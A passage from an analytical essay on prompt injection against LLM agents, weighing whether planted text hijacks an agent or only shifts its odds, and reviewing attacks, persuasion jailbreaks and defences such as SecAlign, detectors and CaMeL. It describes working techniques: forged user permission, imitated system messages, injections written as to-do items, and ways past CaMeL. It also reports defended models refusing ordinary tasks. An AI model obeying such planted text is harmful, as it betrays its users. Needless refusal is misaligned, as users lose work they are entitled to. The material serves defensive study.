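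Gupta and Tembey also report evidence on how much of the outcome is settled before the reply begins. In BASIS, probes trained on outcomes distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. In tests on Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, similar probes scored 0.83 to 0.89, while probes that detected only whether an attack was present scored 0.96 to 0.98. The hidden state before the reply therefore contains a lot of information about what the agent will do. This is consistent with both the takeover and influence accounts, because a strong influence can make an action nearly certain.

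### A misread role followed by ordinary obedience

Suppose the role confusion explanation is right, and an agent obeys a planted command because it mistakes the command for one from the user. The attacker has gained the user's authority for that command, and to a victim whose passwords have been stolen, this looks like a takeover. But the agent is still following its usual rule of doing what the user asks. It resembles Mercier's butcher, who kills a child because he thinks it is a sheep.

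The real user's request also still sounds like it comes from a user and still carries the user's label, so role confusion leaves the agent with two apparent users. If role confusion is what happens, agents should often do both tasks, as many did in AgentDojo, and a later instruction from the user should still affect what they do. Under a "state collapse" of the kind Zhu and colleagues describe, the user's request would stop affecting the agent's behavior.

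If an agent completely mistook a planted command for the user's, it would also follow that command as often as one the user gave. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, GPT-5.4 followed the same text less often when it appeared in a file than when it appeared in the user's prompt. This favours influence, because either the agent seldom makes that mistake completely, or other things also affect whether it complies, such as whether the request fits the job.

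A misread role is therefore best classed as a form of influence that can give a single piece of text as much authority as the user has. The internal evidence mostly fits this. Success rises with role confusion, changing the model's attention to planted text changes some outcomes, and Wen and colleagues directly shifted the odds of compliance on prompts where the model might or might not comply. None of it excludes the mixed account, in which gradual influence eventually changes whose instructions the agent follows. To test for that, researchers would have to raise the user score of a planted command inside a working agent, without altering its words, and measure how much the real user's request still affects what the agent does at each level. A sudden loss of that effect at some level would be a takeover.

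## Can text steer an agent without giving it an instruction?

Testing an agent with text that contains no command is the clearest way to tell whether injection is a takeover or a form of influence. If it is a takeover, the agent mistakes a planted command for its user's, so text without a command should leave the target action about as likely as before. If it is influence, such text could make the action more likely.

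In August 2026, Boix-Adsera and Tessler published the most direct experiment on whether text can steer a model without giving it an instruction. They wanted to know how far they could move a model's answer with text that neither told it what to say nor gave evidence about the question.

### How irrelevant details add up

Each prompt joined an unrelated question to a passage that the researchers could vary. One passage was a list of ten animals drawn from a pool of 200. Another was a story about a walk in the woods, with ten possible wordings for each of its 20 sentences. A third was the same story with typing errors in different places, and a fourth was a block of technical details such as a time and a region. The question was whether the model preferred 5 or 7, whether it was conscious, or whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones.

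The researchers filled the slots at random 12,000 times for each pairing of passage and question, on each of 16 open models that answered without reasoning first. They read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly from the model and fitted this formula:

log-odds(answer) = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

Here β₀ is the model's baseline, *L* is the number of slots, *sᵢ* is the piece of text in slot *i*, and βᵢ(*sᵢ*) is the amount this piece adds or subtracts. Filling the slots at random makes these amounts measurable. Each animal appeared in each position about 60 times while the other nine animals varied freely, so the effects of the other nine roughly cancelled out across those prompts, leaving a rough estimate of that one animal's effect.

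The researchers then tested the formula on prompts they had not used to fit it. The median R², the share of variation in log-odds that the formula explained, was about 0.75. It was usually lower for typing errors and higher for technical details.

That fit alone is fairly weak evidence that the effects add up. In a random prompt most details cancel out, so the log-odds stay within a narrow band, where even a complicated process can look like a sum. Better evidence comes from prompts that combined details all pushing the same way. Their log-odds fell outside that band but often still followed the formula. The gap in log-odds between the most extreme prompts in the two directions averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts.

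Suppose, for example, that a model answers "yes" 12% of the time (log-odds of −2) and a story has 20 details. Each detail can be worded in two ways, one that adds 0.2 to the log-odds and one that subtracts 0.2.

| Details worded to favour "yes" | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 10 of 20 | −2 | 12% |
| 11 of 20 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 15 of 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 of 20 | 2 | 88% |

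Rewording one detail has a small effect, but rewording all of them reverses the answer. Only about 2% of random wordings would bring "yes" to 50% or higher. The distance from the bottom of the table to the top is 8, and the standard deviation among random wordings is 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9, so the full range is about nine standard deviations. Adding up the small effects therefore roughly accounts for the real figure of about ten, and the extreme prompts need not have set off anything new.

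In the researchers' most striking case, rewording a six-sentence version of the story raised Qwen3-8B's probability of answering "yes" to the question about harm from 6% to 99.93%. Another rewording lowered it to 0.000024%. The first change multiplied the odds by about 22,000, which would also raise the probability of a password upload from 0.001% to roughly 17%. The individual cues weren't very weak here, since each sentence must have multiplied the odds by about five on average.

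### Is it really addition?

If the details worked by tripping a switch, their effects would depend heavily on one another. To check, Boix-Adsera and Tessler made lists with ten slots, each filled by one of two animals. They measured all 1,024 possible lists, then repeated this with 15 other sets of animals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the separate effects of single animals explained 87% of the variation in log-odds, and adding the interactions between pairs brought this to 97%. If the log-odds had instead jumped between two fixed levels whenever more than half of ten equally strong cues pointed the same way, single animals would have explained only about two-thirds of the variation. These were random lists, though, so a switch that needed a more extreme list would not have shown up.

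The animals' effects also hardly changed when the researchers reworded the sentence around the list in 15 ways, although each rewording moved the baseline up or down. This supports the influence account's assumption that a piece of text has a fairly stable weight, at least for small changes in the surrounding text. The assumption has limits even here, because the main formula needed a separate number for each position in the list and generally fitted worse when the same animal could appear more than once.

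### Reasoning models

Reasoning before answering might keep an irrelevant list of animals from affecting a model's answer, so the researchers tested several commercial reasoning models. For each model, they chose questions on which it was not already nearly certain. The table gives the answer rates for the two most extreme prompts, from 100 new runs of each.

| Model | Irrelevant text | Answer counted | Lowest | Highest |
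|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | "I am conscious" | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typing errors | One harm to prevent five is right | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | One harm to prevent five is wrong | 8% | 76% |

Some of this seemingly irrelevant text has a plausible connection to the behaviour it changes. The list that made Claude Sonnet 5 say it was conscious included a chimpanzee, a dolphin and a whale. The themes that made GPT-5.6 Sol object to causing harm included mercy, sacrifice and violence. On Qwen2.5-32B, wasps, vipers and vultures pushed answers towards harming one to spare five, while penguins and red pandas pushed them the other way. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that cues may carry weak associations that many models share, which would also explain why a prompt found on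 one model usually pushed others the same way. This explanation works well for animals but less well for the position of a typing error.

### What the experiment leaves out

Every question offered two answers, and the model had little reason to prefer either. But an agent chooses among many possible actions, and it may have strong reasons against the one an attacker wants. If an action had a 0.001% chance of happening, and the 20 details in the invented example added their full 4 to its log-odds, its chance would rise to only about 0.05%. In the real experiment, only the animal lists reversed the usual answer for most models and questions.

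Finding the right details took thousands of queries, and an attacker would seldom know the exact text around a planted passage. The irrelevant text was also part of the user's own message, so the model had no tool label as a reason to discount it. Most importantly, the researchers did not test any harmful action by an agent. They showed that text without a command can have a very large effect on a free choice, but it seems unlikely that a list of animals could get an agent to leak a password.

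### Nudges and sales talk

Agents face fairly free choices when they shop or pick a tool. A nudge, such as a preselected box, steers a choice by changing how the options are presented without removing any of them. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) found that defaults, suggestions and highlighted information influenced models much more than people. Asking a model to reason step by step did not fix this.

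A second experiment, from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), used a simulated shop. The researchers gave agents two product pages and asked them to put the better product in the basket. They sometimes added a short line to one page, for example that the product was a best seller or an expert's top pick. They tested 17 models. For four of them, the table shows how many percentage points the line added to a product's chance of being chosen.

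| Model | Original ratings and prices | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13 | +22 | +53 |
| o3 | +8 | +19 | +48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37 | +44 | +56 |
| GPT-4o | +31 | +34 | +62 |

Thirty people who saw the original versions moved by about 10 points. The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same pairs of products. The same lines moved GPT-5 more than twice as far when the prices matched and little else distinguished the products. One would expect this if a nudge adds a roughly fixed amount to the log-odds.

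The researchers also described the user's preferences to six of the models. The nudges had almost no effect when the user was said to distrust experts' recommendations, but the agents followed them almost every time when the user was said to value such recommendations highly. Cherep and colleagues compare these preferences to switches, because one sentence reorganised the whole decision. But that sentence expressed the user's own preferences, so an abrupt change in what drives an agent's choices need not mean that an outsider has taken over.

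Newer models respond to nudges too. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents, running on six models, to an online grocery store with two products in each category. Preselecting a product raised how often agents chose it from 50% to 92% when they did not reason first and to 86% when they did. Labeling a product as having the highest customer satisfaction raised the rate to 96% and 98%, respectively. Reasoning therefore weakened the effect of preselection but slightly strengthened that of the label. Following the label was reasonable, since the user had stated no preference and a sensible shopper with nothing else to go on would also choose the product that customers liked.

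An agent that responds to empty praise is harder to defend. Agents often find tools in public directories, where each provider writes its own description. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between two tools and added praise that made no checkable claim about what the tool could do. Wang tested four kinds of praise separately and then together, which allows a rough check of whether their effects add up.

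| | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without praise | 53% | 47% |
| Superlatives ("world-class") | +31 points | +39 points |
| Popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promises of happy users | +6 | +4 |
| Chosen with all four | 96% | 90% |
| Prediction from adding the log-odds | 95% | 97% |

The last row is calculated from Wang's figures. The percentage points can't simply be added, because the total for nano would be 115%. Adding log-odds matches the result for nano almost exactly but overshoots for mini, where further praise seems to have had less effect. This check is only rough, because the shares are averaged over many listings and both orders of the two tools, and order had an even larger effect than praise. When the descriptions were identical, the models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

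Wang also praised tools that could not do the job. If the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, with or without praise. If its numerical limit was too low, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%. The rate rose from 8% to 68% for web search, but only from 3% to 13% for data analysis. These increases are about 3.2 and 1.6 in log-odds, so the same praise did not have exactly the same effect on every task, though each figure comes from only a few dozen trials. The results still broadly fit the influence account, since praise could change a choice that the model was already liable to get wrong and had no visible effect when the mismatch was obvious.

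Not every model responds to every phrase. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 used a tool 1.25 to 1.29 times as often as an otherwise identical one when its description included a claim of many users. The same claim had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Persuasion around a fixed request

Persuasion experiments test a slightly different question, because the message does contain a request and the researchers change only the text around it. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) applied classic persuasion techniques to GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations, and the model's compliance with requests it should have refused rose from about 33% to 72%.

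Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) followed this with a stricter study of three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked the models for help in making regulated drugs, and paired every persuasive message with a control of similar length and tone. In one pair, the question came from Marie Curie in the persuasive version and from a stranger standing near her in the control. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

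The increase was smaller than in the first study, but the models and requests had changed, so the difference between the two figures isn't a clean measure of progress. The researchers had also picked drugs for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That was a reasonable way to make an effect visible, but persuasion would probably add less than 16 points for a request that models nearly always refuse.

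First asking an easier question that the model would answer raised compliance the most, from 47% to 83%. This is the foot-in-the-door technique again, and here too the model may simply have been continuing text that now included its own helpful answer. Flattery had one of the smallest effects, raising compliance from 19% to 26%, and the models' written reasoning sometimes identified it as an attempt at persuasion.

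All of these requests came directly from the user, so they were jailbreaks, not injections. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to injection because its attacks combined persuasion with instructions planted in web pages. They redirected agents in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, and small changes to the page or the context often doubled the success rate. Evidently, text that gives no instruction can still affect how often an instruction near it works.

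### When is influence an attack?

An agent booking a hotel should prefer one with better reviews and rule out one that has closed. So influence alone can't make a text an attack.

The grammar of a text also doesn't show whether it is an injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on that statement if it is true and is being cheated if it is false, but the words are the same in both cases. They therefore reject the usual description of injection as instructions hidden in data, and propose judging an action by its context: who is asking, who receives the result, whose information is involved, what kind of action it is, and on what authority.

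Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no defence can be perfect. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but the approval for a payment is genuine in one and forged in the other. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It then falls for the forgery with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so the agent can lower one only by raising the other. To lower both, it needs information that distinguishes the situations, which it could get by checking the approval in the company's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist.

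They also tested how much a claim of authority matters, using 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version said that an automatic reply would be fine, and the other claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B still replied to the first version 50% of the time and to the second 54% of the time. When the user had asked it to reply, it did so about 97% of the time for both versions. The user's request affected the reply rate much more than the false claim of authority did.

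Emails that an automated attacker tailored to the agent led an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the untailored emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. When the researchers told the attacker to use only arguments, such as the harm that a delay would cause, it rarely succeeded against that model. It succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed. For Claude at least, forged permission worked much better than argument, much as imitating a trusted role did in the experiments on role confusion.

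A more useful boundary may be whether the agent's user would accept the influence if they knew about it. Most users would be happy for a true review to affect a purchase, but not for a moral judgement to depend on which animals a page mentions. People could reasonably disagree about empty praise for a tool. This boundary depends on what the user wants and on what is true, neither of which appears in the text.

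### The case for a narrower term

Many researchers would reserve the term "prompt injection" for smuggled instructions. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses "prompt attack" for any attempt to influence a system through hostile input, and "prompt injection" for the kind that exploits a model's failure to tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injections, describes an injected instruction even when the attacker only wants to change which tool the agent uses or what its answer contains. Others use the term more broadly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* extends it to text that shifts an agent's rankings and recommendations.

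One good reason for the narrow usage is that it preserves the comparison with SQL injection that gave the attack its name. It also distinguishes a provider who calls a tool "world-class" from a criminal who plants an instruction to send passwords. Halimeh and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that nudges are routine in web design. If every text that sways an agent were an injection, the word would cover most of the internet. Ordinary advertising also rarely makes an agent act against anything its user has said.

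Someone who prefers the narrow term can add that model hypnosis is irrelevant, because a command could still take over an agent that other text merely influences. The persuasion results make that less likely, since the same request succeeded more or less often depending on text that contained no command. They don't rule it out, because the surrounding text might only change the chance that a command takes over. An experiment could distinguish takeover from influence by first measuring how far a planted command and a set of cues containing no command each shift the log-odds of the same harmful action in the same agent. The researchers would then plant the command together with cues that favour the safe action. Enough of those cues should cancel the command if the effects on the log-odds add together, but they should make little difference if the command has taken over the agent.

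## Which defences follow if injection is a takeover?

If planted text can make an agent work for an attacker, making one dangerous action less likely does little good, because the hijacked agent will do whatever else the attacker asks. A defender has to prevent the takeover, either by restoring the boundary between instructions and data so that the model never obeys text from a web page, or by detecting planted instructions before the agent acts on them. Otherwise, the defender has to make the takeover harmless by ensuring that any component that reads untrusted text cannot command any tools.

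### Training a model to keep instructions and data apart

*StruQ* (2024) tried to give language models something like the two slots Willison hoped for in 2022. An ordinary program puts the trusted prompt in one marked field and the untrusted text in another, and training teaches the model to favour instructions in the prompt field. This stopped many kinds of injections that people wrote by hand, but attacks that a computer optimised against the model often still worked.

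*SecAlign* (2024) kept the fields and changed the training. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version of the method, Meta-SecAlign. The trainers take an ordinary question with accompanying data and insert an unrelated instruction at the start or end of the data. They collect the undefended model's answers to both the question and the inserted instruction, then train the model to prefer the answer to the question. *SecAlign* reports that optimised attacks succeeded against its defence less than a quarter as often as against StruQ.

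The marked fields still reach the model as one stream of tokens, so the boundary is only as good as the training.

### How these defences fared against attackers who adapt

Developers usually tested such defences on a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and revise the text until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against injection and jailbreaks this way. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The table gives the paper's results for the injection defences most relevant to the hijack account.

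| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where text came from | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate fields | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect planted instructions | Above 90% |
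| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The tests used different tasks, so we can't use the figures to rank the defences. The figures are also closer to worst cases than to everyday risks, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, could see each detector's confidence.

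Most of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated system messages, which fits the evidence on role confusion. The models had learned to resist the kinds of injection they were trained on, but they still gave too much weight to text that sounded authoritative.

MELON runs the agent with and without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. It relies on Zhu and colleagues' idea of a "state collapse", in which a successful injection makes the agent's next action independent of the user's task. Even without using any knowledge of the defence, Nasr and colleagues found texts that produced the harmful call only when the user's real request was present. This result matters for the theory as well as the defence, because a state collapse should have produced the call in both runs. Someone who sees injection as a takeover could reply that the user's request helped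 to determine whether the takeover happened.

Detectors also fail against much weaker attackers. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who had six rounds of revision and could see only whether each attempt had worked. Against PIGuard on a GPT-4o-mini agent, the success rate rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28% with the revised ones. That is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached, probably in part because this attacker had less feedback and made fewer attempts.

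Ma and colleagues also sorted the user's tasks by how much they left open. Some requests specified everything, such as changing an address to a given one, while others left the action to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 17% of the time on fully specified requests and 54% of the time on requests that left the action open. An attacker who can add to a to-do list can write the harmful action as one more item, which need not look like an attempt to override anyone. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also removed text that agents needed, and cut agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

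### A better target for training

Chen, Peng and colleagues think Meta-SecAlign failed partly because its training pulled the model back towards its old behaviour. Write *x_clean* for a prompt with its original data and *x_inj* for the same prompt with a planted instruction. An ideal defended model would respond to the planted version exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one:

P_ideal(response | x_inj) = P_undefended(response | x_clean)

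Nobody has such a model, but the trainers made *x_inj* from *x_clean* themselves, so they can calculate the right-hand side. Their method, SecPO, trains the model to increase this score:

β log [P(good | x_inj) / P_undefended(good | x_clean)] − β log [P(bad | x_inj) / P_undefended(bad | x_clean)]

Here "good" is the answer to the user's question, "bad" is the answer to the planted instruction, and β controls how close training keeps the model to the reference model. Meta-SecAlign's score is the same except that it has *x_inj* in the denominators too, so it measures progress relative to the behaviour that the trainers want to remove.

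Suppose the undefended model gives the bad answer 60% of the time with the planted instruction and 0.01% of the time without it. If training has brought the rate down to 6%, Meta-SecAlign's score registers a tenfold improvement. SecPO's score registers a rate that is still 600 times too high, and training keeps pushing. (These figures are illustrative.)

The researchers also trained the model on stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 candidates that another model had written. With both changes, an attacker who made 800 attempts per task broke 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks on a Qwen3.6-27B model, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The defended model did about as well as the undefended one on nine tests of ordinary ability.

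This is a large improvement, and the goal makes sense under either account. In the influence formula, the planted instruction would ideally have a weight *w* of zero for every action. But the method assumes that someone has already labelled each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and that the agent should follow no instruction in the untrusted part. It doesn't cover text such as a project's instruction file, which the user wants a coding agent to follow.

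Training a model to ignore directions in tool outputs can stop it from doing its job. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to change a password without further help from the user. The undefended model retrieved the verification code through its tools and finished the task. A defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, because its training had often penalised acting on directions in tool outputs and had seldom rewarded doing so.

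To correct this, Dhouib and colleagues had each model generate practice tasks that it could finish only by following legitimate guidance from a tool. They then planted injections in those tasks and trained the model to behave as it had on the clean versions. On a Gemma model, attack success in AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed fell by one percentage point. A later version of SecAlign was equally resistant but reduced task completion by seven points. All these attacks were fixed in advance, so the 1.0% is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

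Other researchers have found similar drawbacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that models trained with StruQ and SecAlign became somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this kind of training to shortcuts that make models refuse harmless requests.

### When more attacks make a weaker defence

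If training on attacks makes an agent safer, training on a larger collection of successful attacks should make it safer still. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. On Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671.

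The researchers trained each model on each collection, either by having it imitate good behaviour or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They then tried three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
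|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but three of the gaps are only one or two of the 40 tasks. The gap in the top row is 19 tasks to 11, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in ten if the two agents were equally resistant. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that training on more attacks improves the defence, but only modest evidence that it weakens it. Zorz notes that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the results also don't show that training was worse than no training.

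Some of the agents with low attack rates also became much worse at ordinary tasks, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer chances. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before imitation training and only 15 to 16% after it.

He, Wang and colleagues suspect that attack tools such as RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing the same few tricks in new words. To check, they had a model rate from 0 to 1 how well the techniques in each tool's attacks explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early. The researchers' own tool, which gets an extra reward for each new technique, reached about 0.6. Agents trained on its attacks with an improved method resisted nearly all fixed attacks, and attackers who kept revising their text succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

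If this explanation is right, training seems to have taught the agents to give less weight to particular kinds of text, so the variety of the examples mattered more than the number. It would not have taught them a general rule against following instructions found in data, since an agent with such a rule should resist a new trick about as well as an old one.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

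A different approach limits what the model can do without making it any harder to fool. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model gets only a placeholder for the summary. It can use the placeholder to have the software display the summary, but it never reads the summary itself.

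This design can still let an attacker change the data that an action uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and a line planted there could make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent would then send the document to the attacker, even though the privileged model had chosen the right action.

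CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes that gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. In Bob's case, the program opens the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
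2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools itself.
3. When a line involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address comes from the notes, so it carries their tag, and so does anything derived from it.
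5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags. It might allow the document to go to an address that the user already trusts, and otherwise block the call or ask the user.

The tags work much like Hardy's capabilities, and the interpreter keeps them outside the model. Nothing an attacker writes can change the plan, because the privileged model finishes it before anyone opens the notes. The protection still depends on the interpreter working correctly and the policies being sensible.

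### What separation costs

The privileged model has to plan without access to anything the tools return. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and it cannot plan for a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the actions are in the list. Agents built this way finish fewer tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025), which Willison recommended, describes designs with a similar trade-off, which gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

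Estimates of the loss vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as SecureClaw's own design. That test ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall and had the highest cost on four of five models.

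CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on industrial tasks that one agent divides among several specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around the protection. When one CaMeL agent gives work to another, it may paste untrusted text into the request. The second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction and can write it into the plan. Passing instructions and data between agents separately prevents this. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL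 and never with this change. The test used fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL had passed between agents in this way, which is more informative than the success rates.

Other successors extend the idea. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs, so a company could, for example, reject any plan that disconnects a computer from the network without approval. *SPA* (2026) adapts planning in advance to agents that persist across several requests. It also describes ACE, an earlier design that hides the names and descriptions of installed tools from the planner. Hiding them should help against the kind of promotional language that swayed the agents in Wang's experiment.

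Controlling where data can go doesn't always make an agent less useful. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that its rules on data flow raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by 12.7 percentage points on average and cut attack success by 23.7 points. But for one model that was already nearly perfect, the rules blocked some safe actions.

### A planted command and a dishonest review

Suppose a user asks for the best-reviewed hotel in Lisbon under €150 a night. Before it sees any reviews, the privileged model might write this plan:

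```
hotels  = search_hotels(city="Lisbon", max_price=150)
reviews = get_reviews(hotels)
choice  = ask_reader("Which hotel do guests like most?", reviews)
show_user(choice)
```

One of the reviews contains an attacker's instruction to email a scan of the user's passport to a stranger. The quarantined model reads it and may even try to follow it, but it has no tools. The interpreter runs only the lines in the plan, and none of them opens the user's files or sends an email, so the most the quarantined model can do is name the wrong hotel.

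Suppose instead that a hotel's owner has posted a glowing review under a false name. The review contains no instruction, and the quarantined model follows the plan by taking it into account. The model names the owner's hotel, and the interpreter shows that name to the user. The user has received bad advice even though every part of CaMeL worked as intended.

The table gives illustrative numbers for both cases. The passport rows reuse the earlier figures for a password upload. The last row assumes a dishonest review with w = 1.5 and four equally good hotels, so each hotel would normally have a 25% chance.

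| Outcome | Ordinary agent | Agent with separation |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the passport, if injection is a takeover (h = 0.16) | about 16% | 0% |
| Sends the passport, if injection is influence (w = 3) | about 0.02% | 0% |
| Recommends the dishonest hotel (w = 1.5) | about 60% | about 60% |

Separation prevents the email under both accounts, because it doesn't depend on how the quarantined model responds to the planted text. A defender can therefore test this kind of protection without deciding which account is right. To test another defence that works outside the model, *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had already been completely compromised.

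The dishonest review remains a problem because the plan leaves a choice to untrusted text. Security researchers call exploiting such a choice branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary injection, which adds actions that the plan never included. In branch steering, the attacker supplies data that leads the agent down a path the plan already allows, without giving it new instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that an agent operating a computer through its screen is vulnerable to the same attack, because a fake button can lead it to a dangerous step that its plan permits.

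If the user had also asked the agent to book the hotel, the same review could cost them money. A policy could block payment to any hotel whose name came from untrusted text, but every review on the site is tagged as untrusted, so the policy would also block bookings based on honest reviews.

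## Which defences follow if injection is influence?

An agent that uses reviews to choose a hotel has to let them affect its choice. If injection is influence, a dishonest review and a planted command both exploit that dependence. A defender can't remove the dependence without making the agent useless, but can weaken the influence and limit the damage it does.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some influence to remain. It considers models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. Let *D* measure how far the two kinds of representation differ, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible test of where a text came from will be wrong in (1 − *D*)/2 of cases. Any overlap therefore leaves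 some error, but it may be tiny, such as one case in 2,000 when *D* is 0.999.

Suppose a harmful action has log-odds *b* on a clean page, planted text adds *w*, and the action would cost the user an amount *L*. Then

expected loss = p × L, where log-odds(p) = b + w

When the action is rare, lowering either *b* or *w* by 2.3 makes it about a tenth as likely. Cutting *L* to a tenth reduces the expected loss by about the same factor.

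### Testing for movement as well as success

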